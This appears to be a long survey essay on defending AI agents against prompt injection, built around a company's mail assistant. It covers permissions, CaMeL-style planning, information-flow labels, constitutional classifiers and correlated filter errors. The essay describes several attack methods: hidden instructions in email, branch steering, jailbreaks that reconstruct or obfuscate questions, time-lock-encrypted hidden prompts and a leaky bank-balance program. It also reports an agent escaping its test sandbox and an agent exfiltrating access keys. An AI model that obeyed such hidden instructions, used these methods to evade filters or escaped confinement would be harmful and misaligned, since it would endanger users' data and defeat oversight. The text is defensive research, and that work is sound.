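| Slack (workplace chat) | 74.3% | 3.8% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Travel | 27.1% | 7.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
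| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 26.7% | 0.8% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Average | 44.4% | 4.3% | 83.8% | 82.0% |

Workspace is closest to the mail assistant, and there the protection lowered the task completion rate by 7.5 percentage points when there were no attacks. But during attacks, the protected agent completed 62.1 per cent of tasks and the undefended one 38.3 per cent.

A much simpler defence achieved most of AgentSandbox's protection. It asked the model at the start which tools the task required and withheld the others, which cut the average attack success rate to 8.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack to 71.2 per cent, so AgentSandbox's additional mechanisms improved usefulness more than security.

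We can infer little from these results about a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed style of attack, a message telling the agent to do something else first, and Nasr and colleagues later showed that such tests can be badly misleading. AgentSandbox also enforces its limits only partly outside the model, because its data minimiser and some of its checks are prompts to a language model.

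### Are better models enough?

One objection to isolation and permission limits is that models are getting better at resisting attacks without them. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. Opus 4.5 had done far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark.

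Developers can also train a model to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small open model this way on 1,500 practice tasks. On 500 new tasks, its rate of exceeding its authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64 to 98 per cent. External controls, by contrast, take engineering work and can stop legitimate tasks.

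*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons not to let a model decide which actions are allowed. First, a request in ordinary language is often ambiguous about what it authorises, and a model that both interprets the request and decides what is allowed can get both wrong together. Second, the model's behaviour may change between runs or with a small change of input, while a reference monitor checks each action separately.

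In an exercise at Anthropic, an employee playing the attacker persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent the colleague's access keys to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Keeping the keys out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped it. Better recognition of the user's wishes would not have helped, because the instruction did come from the user.

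Better models may well be enough for an assistant that has no access to anything valuable. For one with access to confidential contracts, an attack success rate of 5 per cent after 100 attempts is too high to rely on the model alone. Tu and Tu likewise recommend their own method as an addition to permission checks and sandboxing.

### Will capable models break out?

The opposite objection is that models are becoming too capable for any confinement to hold. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data.

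*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the test environment only partly implemented complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege, so the incident does not prove that confinement cannot work. The paper adds that people can read, analyse and tighten explicit rules. If the rules keep their meaning and the monitor works, removing a permission never makes an earlier prohibition ineffective, whereas retraining a model might.

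This reply is a sound explanation of what went wrong, and it identifies faults that engineers can repair, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the next sandbox. If every escape is treated as evidence that the principles were applied incompletely, no escape could ever be evidence against the principles themselves. An engineer also needs to know whether the principles have been fully applied before an escape happens.

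Anderson proposed making the monitor small enough to analyse and test completely, but many modern sandboxes depend on large general-purpose software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays the conclusion, drawn from a test of a model specialised in cybersecurity, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that adequate confinement is difficult to build and validate, especially when it relies on large shared services. Confinement is also difficult to operate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, staff noticed suspicious activity in June but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

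The reply is therefore insufficient for a highly capable agent that can run its own code on a large system. It is more persuasive for an agent with a few narrow tools, because the agent has far less software to attack and engineers could realistically check all of it.

Narrow tools can still connect one agent to another. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that agents in separate sandboxes can leave instructions for each other in any channel they share, including email. An attacker could use this to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In the mail company's case, a reply could pass every check on its address and still carry a hidden instruction to a customer's own assistant.

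### The mail assistant behind a boundary

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes agents by seven properties: how trustworthy their inputs are, how sensitive their data are, who determines the workflow, which actions they can take, what they keep in memory, which tools they have and what kind of interface they offer. More flexibility in any of these generally gives attackers more opportunities. The company cannot stop reading mail from strangers, so it has to reduce flexibility in other properties.

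The boundary includes the mailbox, the document search, outgoing mail, any notes the assistant saves between conversations, and the links and images in its replies, which can carry data out. The trusted computing base consists of the server that runs the tools, its operating system, the rules, the document labels, the list of correspondents and the log. The passwords for the mailbox and document store stay on that server, where the model cannot read them.

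How the company sets the assistant's permissions should depend on who assigned the task. When an employee makes a request, the system can determine the permissions from that request before it adds any incoming email to the prompt. When the assistant automatically answers a stranger, the stranger's email is in effect the task description, so a classifier that set permissions by reading it would let the stranger ask for them. The company should instead fix one set of permissions in advance for all such replies.

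The rule about releasable documents should also take the correspondent into account. The mail server, not the model, supplies the correspondent's identity to the document search, which returns only documents that this correspondent may see. A hidden instruction can still make the assistant request another customer's contract, but the search will return nothing. The log records the request, the refusal and the mail in the prompt, so staff can find out who sent the instruction.

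| Restriction on automatic replies | What the company loses |
|---|---|
| Search only documents that this correspondent may see | Answers based on how staff solved the same problem for another customer |
| Read only the current conversation | Answers that depend on earlier mail about the same order |
| Reply only to the address that wrote in | Copying in the customer's accountant or forwarding a question to a colleague |
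| Send plain text without links or images | Tracking links, diagrams and payment pages |
| Save no notes between conversations | Remembering a customer's preferences |
| Follow a fixed order of reading, searching and drafting | Handling unusual requests that need several rounds of searching |

These limits will affect legitimate users. A customer who writes from a new address will get only public information until an employee adds the address to the list. For requests from employees, a permission classifier as accurate as those in Noyan's test would leave between 11 and 21 of every 100 tasks without a permission they need. A person would have to grant an exception for each of these tasks, and people who grant exceptions all day tend to stop reading the requests.

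The company can recover some of this usefulness by letting the assistant draft emails it isn't allowed to send. An employee then adds the accountant's address or attaches the diagram. This works for a few dozen unusual emails a day, but if most emails need an employee to finish them, the assistant is only a drafting tool and the company still needs the staff to answer its mail.

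## Separating instructions from data

Permissions limit the damage a hidden instruction can do, but engineers would prefer a system that never treats untrusted text as an instruction. They have largely achieved this for two older kinds of attack.

### Two classical remedies

In a buffer overflow, a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for input, such as 64 characters for a name, but does not check the input's length. An attacker sends a longer input that contains machine code, overwrites the neighbouring memory and makes the processor jump to that code. The remedy is to make each region of memory writable or executable, but never both. Input has to go into writable memory, so the processor will not run it. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of the program's own code, which the remedy does not block because that code is already executable.

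SQL injection exploits the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website builds this command around whatever a visitor types:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[typed text]'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every customer, so the database returns the whole table. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the typed text separately. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database only looks for a customer whose name matches the typed text.

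Both remedies depend on where the input sits rather than what it contains, so neither has to recognise an attack. Both are also deterministic. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a processor that enforced the rule only with some probability. An engineer who relies on a language model to keep instructions and data apart is in roughly that position.

### Why language models are different

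SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and David C writes that it peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He doubts that prompt injection will go the same way, because a model's single stream of tokens has no placeholder for data. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with safeguards outside the model, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

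This is a judgement about how current models work, and it does not prove that a remedy is impossible. It also applies only to the model itself, and a system built around a model can still have a firm boundary between instructions and data.

Useful agents must also sometimes follow instructions they find. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and a mail assistant is supposed to act when a customer writes "please send me the March invoice again." Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web browser, which runs code from strangers. The browser tracks which address each script came from and restricts what the script can reach. Agents usually can't reliably identify where an instruction came from or confine its effects.

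### Marking, training and architecture

The easiest remedy is to mark the data, either by putting delimiters or tags around outside text or by encoding it so that it looks different from the prompt. Developers can also train the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested such training on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the easiest tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Training on examples of good answers cut the attack success rate from 4.24 to 0.91 per cent and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 25 to 32 per cent. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers cut the attack success rate to zero, but task completion fell to 28 per cent. Training can therefore improve both security and usefulness, but the attacks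 in this test did not adapt to the defence. Adaptive attackers have broken other defences based on marking and training almost every time.

A delimiter is itself text, so an attacker can imitate it. Changing the model's architecture avoids this weakness. Instructional Segment Embedding, for example, adds a signal to the numbers representing each token to mark which part of the prompt it came from, and an attacker cannot forge this signal by typing. But the model has to learn from examples how to use the signal, and an unfamiliar input may get around what it has learned. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) classes the method as a heuristic defence, which offers no firm guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade any separation that depends on the model. The evidence for this is the poor record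 of such defences so far, which is enough to justify looking for a boundary outside the model.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

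1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program calls for it. It returns a value in a form that the plan has specified, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries these records over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments against a policy.

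Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. In simplified form, the plan is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = ask_quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth line, because the program was complete before either model processed his message. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that only trusted input determines which actions the program can take and under what conditions. The attacker may still cause the quarantined model to return his own address instead of Bob's. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop this, because the interpreter records that `email` came from the channel. However, the policy would also block the message when the address really is Bob's.

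### What CaMeL gains and costs

Two groups with competing systems have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but with no attack under way, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may account for some of the difference.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. With the policies off, a few attacks succeeded. They also sorted the 144 task-attack combinations by difficulty. In 97 of them, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading was usually enough. The policies mattered mainly in the other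 47, a difference that a single success rate for the whole benchmark doesn't show.

One task in the easy group told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With no policies to stop it, CaMeL's planner unexpectedly wrote a program that made every tool available and used the file's contents to determine which to call, which handed control back to whoever had written the file.

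Tasks fail mainly because the planner fixes the plan before seeing the data, or because a policy forbids a flow of information that the task requires. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies and found that the first problem caused most failures. An ordinary agent can run another search when it finds it needs one, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner foresaw the need. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, this lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A better planner can reduce failures of the first kind but not the second.

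### Labels that accumulate

CaMeL's records of origin and permitted readers are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. In an ordinary program, if c = a + b, then c takes the labels of a and b and no others. A language model mixes everything in its prompt, and nobody can say reliably which parts affected a given word of the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. If input i has possible sources Sᵢ and permitted readers Rᵢ, then

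sources(output) = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

readers(output) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Suppose Anna and the staff may read one document, and Boris and the staff may read another. Only the staff may read a summary of both. The summary becomes part of the conversation, so it is an input to the next step. As the conversation goes on, the list of sources can only grow and the list of permitted readers can only shrink, until the agent is allowed to do very little.

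Costa and colleagues measured this effect at Microsoft by adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and comparing it with their own design, FIDES. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
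| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent's score on the Slack tasks fell from 93 to 20 per cent because the policies restricted everything it did after it read its first untrusted message. The travel tasks were an exception because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

FIDES slows the accumulation of restrictions by hiding some data from its planner. Unlike CaMeL's planner, this one plans one step at a time and can see the results of earlier steps. When a result would add a restriction to the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation takes on its labels.

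With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine after checking the benchmark's verdicts by hand. With policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. These 21 succeeded because the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. FIDES did poorly on the travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised that score from 41 to 68 per cent.

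### Finer labels and approved exceptions

Labelling smaller pieces of data also helps. A mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, so the address may be trusted even when the text of the email is not.

Costa and colleagues also propose labels that record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A policy could therefore allow the planner to receive a yes-or-no answer about whether an email contains a meeting request, because one bit is too little to hold a hidden instruction. But 20 such answers together can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and CaMeL's software retried failed plans without tracking what each failure revealed, so repeated attempts could extract the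 secret one bit at a time.

Another proposal, which Costa and colleagues attribute to Siddiqui and colleagues, is to find the few inputs that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. The new answer then needs only those inputs' labels.

Some legitimate tasks will break the rules however fine the labels are, so the system needs a way to approve exceptions. An exception can be an endorsement, which treats an untrusted value as trusted, or a declassification, which lets more people read a secret. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every endorsement is an explicit step that a reviewer can find. They gave a computer-checked proof that endorsing a value's origin does not weaken the protection of secrets. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked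 runs.

They wanted a proof partly because tracking is easy to get wrong. Their example for CaMeL, based on one from the 1970s, leaks whether a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold. One way to write it is:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line changes `tmp`, and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold, although no value labelled secret reached the email tool. An outsider cannot write this program himself, because CaMeL's planner never reads his text. The flaw matters more if the planner has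 a backdoor or writes such a pattern by mistake.

### Several agents and many branches

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that connecting secure agents can produce an insecure system. They ran three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie. The coordinator sent the messaging agent a request that combined the instruction "Send this summary to Julie" with the text of the summary. The messaging agent trusted the whole request, so an instruction hidden in the database reached its planner, which planned an extra email to an outside address.

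Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, works like a parameterised query. One agent calls another with a fixed instruction and passes the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no extra defence, though they warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

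Agents that operate a screen need far more complicated plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a planner that wrote instructions for every situation it could foresee, without seeing the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, this system solved 31 on a single attempt and 62 at least once in five attempts, so the paper's figure of 57 per cent retained performance depends on allowing five attempts.

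More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker selects an instruction already in the plan instead of adding one, like the attackers who reused a program's own code.

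Two other proposals from 2026 restrict the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* fixes in advance what each branch may do, including which sites it may contact. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the security team's approval before a computer is disconnected from the network. If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

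### One request through the mail assistant

A customer, Ms Berg, writes to ask when her order will arrive. The answer is in the production schedule, a confidential file that lists every customer's orders. An employee tells the assistant to answer her from the schedule, and a CaMeL-style planner writes a four-step plan: read her mail, open the schedule, have the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and send the draft to Ms Berg.

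| Value | Possible sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Berg's mail | Ms Berg | Ms Berg, staff |
| Production schedule | Company | Staff |
| Draft reply | Ms Berg, company | Staff |

The interpreter does not send the draft to Ms Berg, because she is not one of its permitted readers. It would block the draft even if the text contained only her own delivery date, because the model that wrote it had the whole schedule in its prompt.

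The company can avoid this problem with a narrow exception, a declassification rule that allows a customer to see the delivery date of her own order. An ordinary program finds Ms Berg's order number in the company's records and copies the delivery date from the schedule. The quarantined model then drafts the reply from only the mail and that date, so Ms Berg may read it.

Now suppose that the mail is hostile:

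| What the mail contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to send the schedule to another address | The attack fails, because the plan has no such step |
| A hidden instruction to paste the schedule into the reply | The attack fails, because the drafting model has only the date |
| A false statement that a colleague promised free delivery, and a request to confirm the arrangements | The reply may confirm free delivery |

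The false statement breaks no rule. It does not tell the model to do anything unusual, the plan runs as written, and the reply contains no secret and goes to a permitted reader. The label records that Ms Berg influenced the reply, but a rule against sending such replies would prevent the assistant from answering anybody's question. Similarly, in both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had changed the file. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot stop such attacks, because stopping them requires judging whether the content is true or suspicious.

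The company could have the program insert the date into a fixed sentence, so that nothing in the mail affects the wording, but then the assistant could not respond to anything else Ms Berg wrote. Or an employee could check any reply that mentions prices or terms. For automatic replies, the company has to fix the plans in advance, as it does the permissions. It has to write one plan for each common kind of question and pass all other mail to its staff.

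## Using models to check other models

Fixed rules did not stop the mail that falsely claimed a colleague had promised free delivery. Instead of paying an employee to check such replies, the company could use a learned filter, which is a trained model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions.

### The AI firewall

Zhu and colleagues proposed an AI firewall around a model whose inner workings the company using it cannot see. The firewall checks prompts for attacks and replies for policy violations, and it may rewrite either. It can also store a user's earlier prompts, since a series of them may reveal an intention that no single prompt does, and set which tools the model can use for each request. In a related scheme, the model drafts ten replies and a second model picks the one that best follows the company's policy, at about ten times the usual cost.

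A company that has the model's weights can add an integrated firewall, which monitors the model's internal activity for patterns associated with false or unethical output. Zhu and colleagues thought the two kinds of firewall together might be stronger than either alone.

They did not specify how capable the filter must be. A weak filter may not understand a disguised request that the model behind it does. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 avoided this problem because ChatGPT, which understands language much better, wrote its prompts and could refuse to pass on a forbidden request. A company that builds its assistant on the best available model has no stronger model to check it with.

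### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has tested learned filters more thoroughly than most developers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They built the filters in four steps:

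1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training wrote example questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model invented further attacks.
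4. The researchers trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. After each token, the second one estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

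A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than the unprotected model, and used 23.7 per cent more computation. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. Human attackers did not test this version, so the evidence that it is robust is weaker than for the prototype.

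One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak against the prototype, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. In a later summary, Anthropic did count one universal jailbreak from a bug-bounty programme.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". A filter that checks only the answer may not flag it.

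They therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the more expensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

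probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers that describes the activity, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes a anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combined the probe's score with the external classifier's, weighted 55 to 45.

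| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws found / attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, using about 1 per cent of what Claude Opus 4 itself needs to run, according to Anthropic. Its refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.073 per cent for the rebuilt first-generation system. Comparing it with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent overstates the improvement.

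The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. If flaws had been as common as in the first generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

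All these filters look for one family of topics that a constitution can describe fairly well. A request for weapons instructions is suspicious whoever sends it, but "please send the contract" may be an attack or a customer's ordinary request. The mail company therefore cannot assume that a filter for its own purpose would work as well.

### A monitor that is usually right

A learned filter that decides which actions may go ahead acts as a reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to a monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time therefore applies to it, because an attacker can search for the remaining 1 per cent. A small chance of failure can be acceptable, as it is in cryptography. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and cryptographers have good reasons to think that no practical search does much better. The filter's 1 per cent failure rate,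 however, is an average over test cases, and nothing comparable limits how quickly an attacker can find the failures.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that learned filters are also vulnerable because language models work internally with continuous numbers. An attacker can use optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation, changing the text little by little to lower the filter's score. Adaptive attackers have already beaten most of the learned filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

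An attacker facing a well-trained model with a filter in front of it can use a different trick on each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks developed separately against a model and its filter got past both when combined. In a hostile email, one passage might get the assistant to reveal a contract while another gets the filter to classify the exchange as routine. An attacker with enough access can also corrupt a filter during its training.

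### Computational limits of filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can recognise harmful prompts. Their attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter does not.

The lock is a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can solve at once but which costs everybody else a long calculation that extra processors do not shorten. The puzzle they use asks for

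r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p × q

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and p and q are prime numbers that only the maker knows. A solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. The maker can take a shortcut by dividing 2ᵗ by (p − 1)(q − 1) and using the remainder as the exponent of r. If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴, which is also 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

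An attacker encrypts an instruction with a key derived from the answer to a puzzle, which makes the instruction look like a string of random numbers. He then generates an ordinary-looking prompt, using the encrypted instruction in place of the random numbers that pick each token. The model works back from the text to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

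The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter is much faster than the model and cannot see its internals when screening prompts.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in.
- The model contains the procedure for recovering and obeying such messages. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived.

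A related theorem covers filters on outputs, even ones that run for longer than the model. It applies where harm is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

Because the theorem relies on an assumption about the model, it rules out a fast filter that works for every model but is weak evidence about whether one could guard a particular model. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's first filters crudely resemble Ball and colleagues' construction, because the model assembled a question that the input filter had missed. The exchange classifier could still detect the question once the answer began to appear.

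Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That follows if "safe" means guaranteed to be safe, but a filter can still raise the work factor, the effort an attack requires. Zhu and colleagues recommended accepting an arms race in which it is sometimes enough to make attacks harder. Attackers testing Anthropic's final system needed 30 hours to find the one serious flaw in it. Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and it normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly. Its score fell to 49 per cent when the questions were rewritten using one evasive attack, and to 32.3 per cent with another.

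That loss badly hurts someone who wants help with a long scientific project, but copying out a contract takes hardly any reasoning, so the mail company would benefit less. Also, only the person who discovers an attack has to do the work of finding it, and others can reuse it with little effort until the filter's developers find out.

### Do several filters give independent protection?

Suppose each of two filters misses 1 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. If the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, together they miss 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as many. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts then has a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once, compared with 3 per cent if the filters' mistakes are independent.

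The general formula for two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. In the example, ρ is about 0.5.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran each version on a million random tests. Every version was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes,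 and some inputs were hard to handle.

Language models have much in common because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, especially between models with the same developer or basic architecture, and also between accurate models. A company that buys the two best model-based filters may therefore get less extra protection from the second than it expects.

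Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many judges with this correlation one adds, the number never rises above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do so on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable readings, but the correlation was similar in a test of which of two answers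 is better.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to the mail company's problem. It uses 560 actions that a system should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 per cent of them. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1 per cent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 per cent. The second judge therefore missed about half of what the first did, as in the example above. A set of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

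The rules make different mistakes, apparently because they match patterns in the text instead of interpreting it. However, their developers had patched them to handle many of these cases, and the rules missed 52.9 per cent of actions from an unfamiliar field. No one adapted an attack to the combination, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' correlation came from how they work and how much from some cases being hard for any judge.

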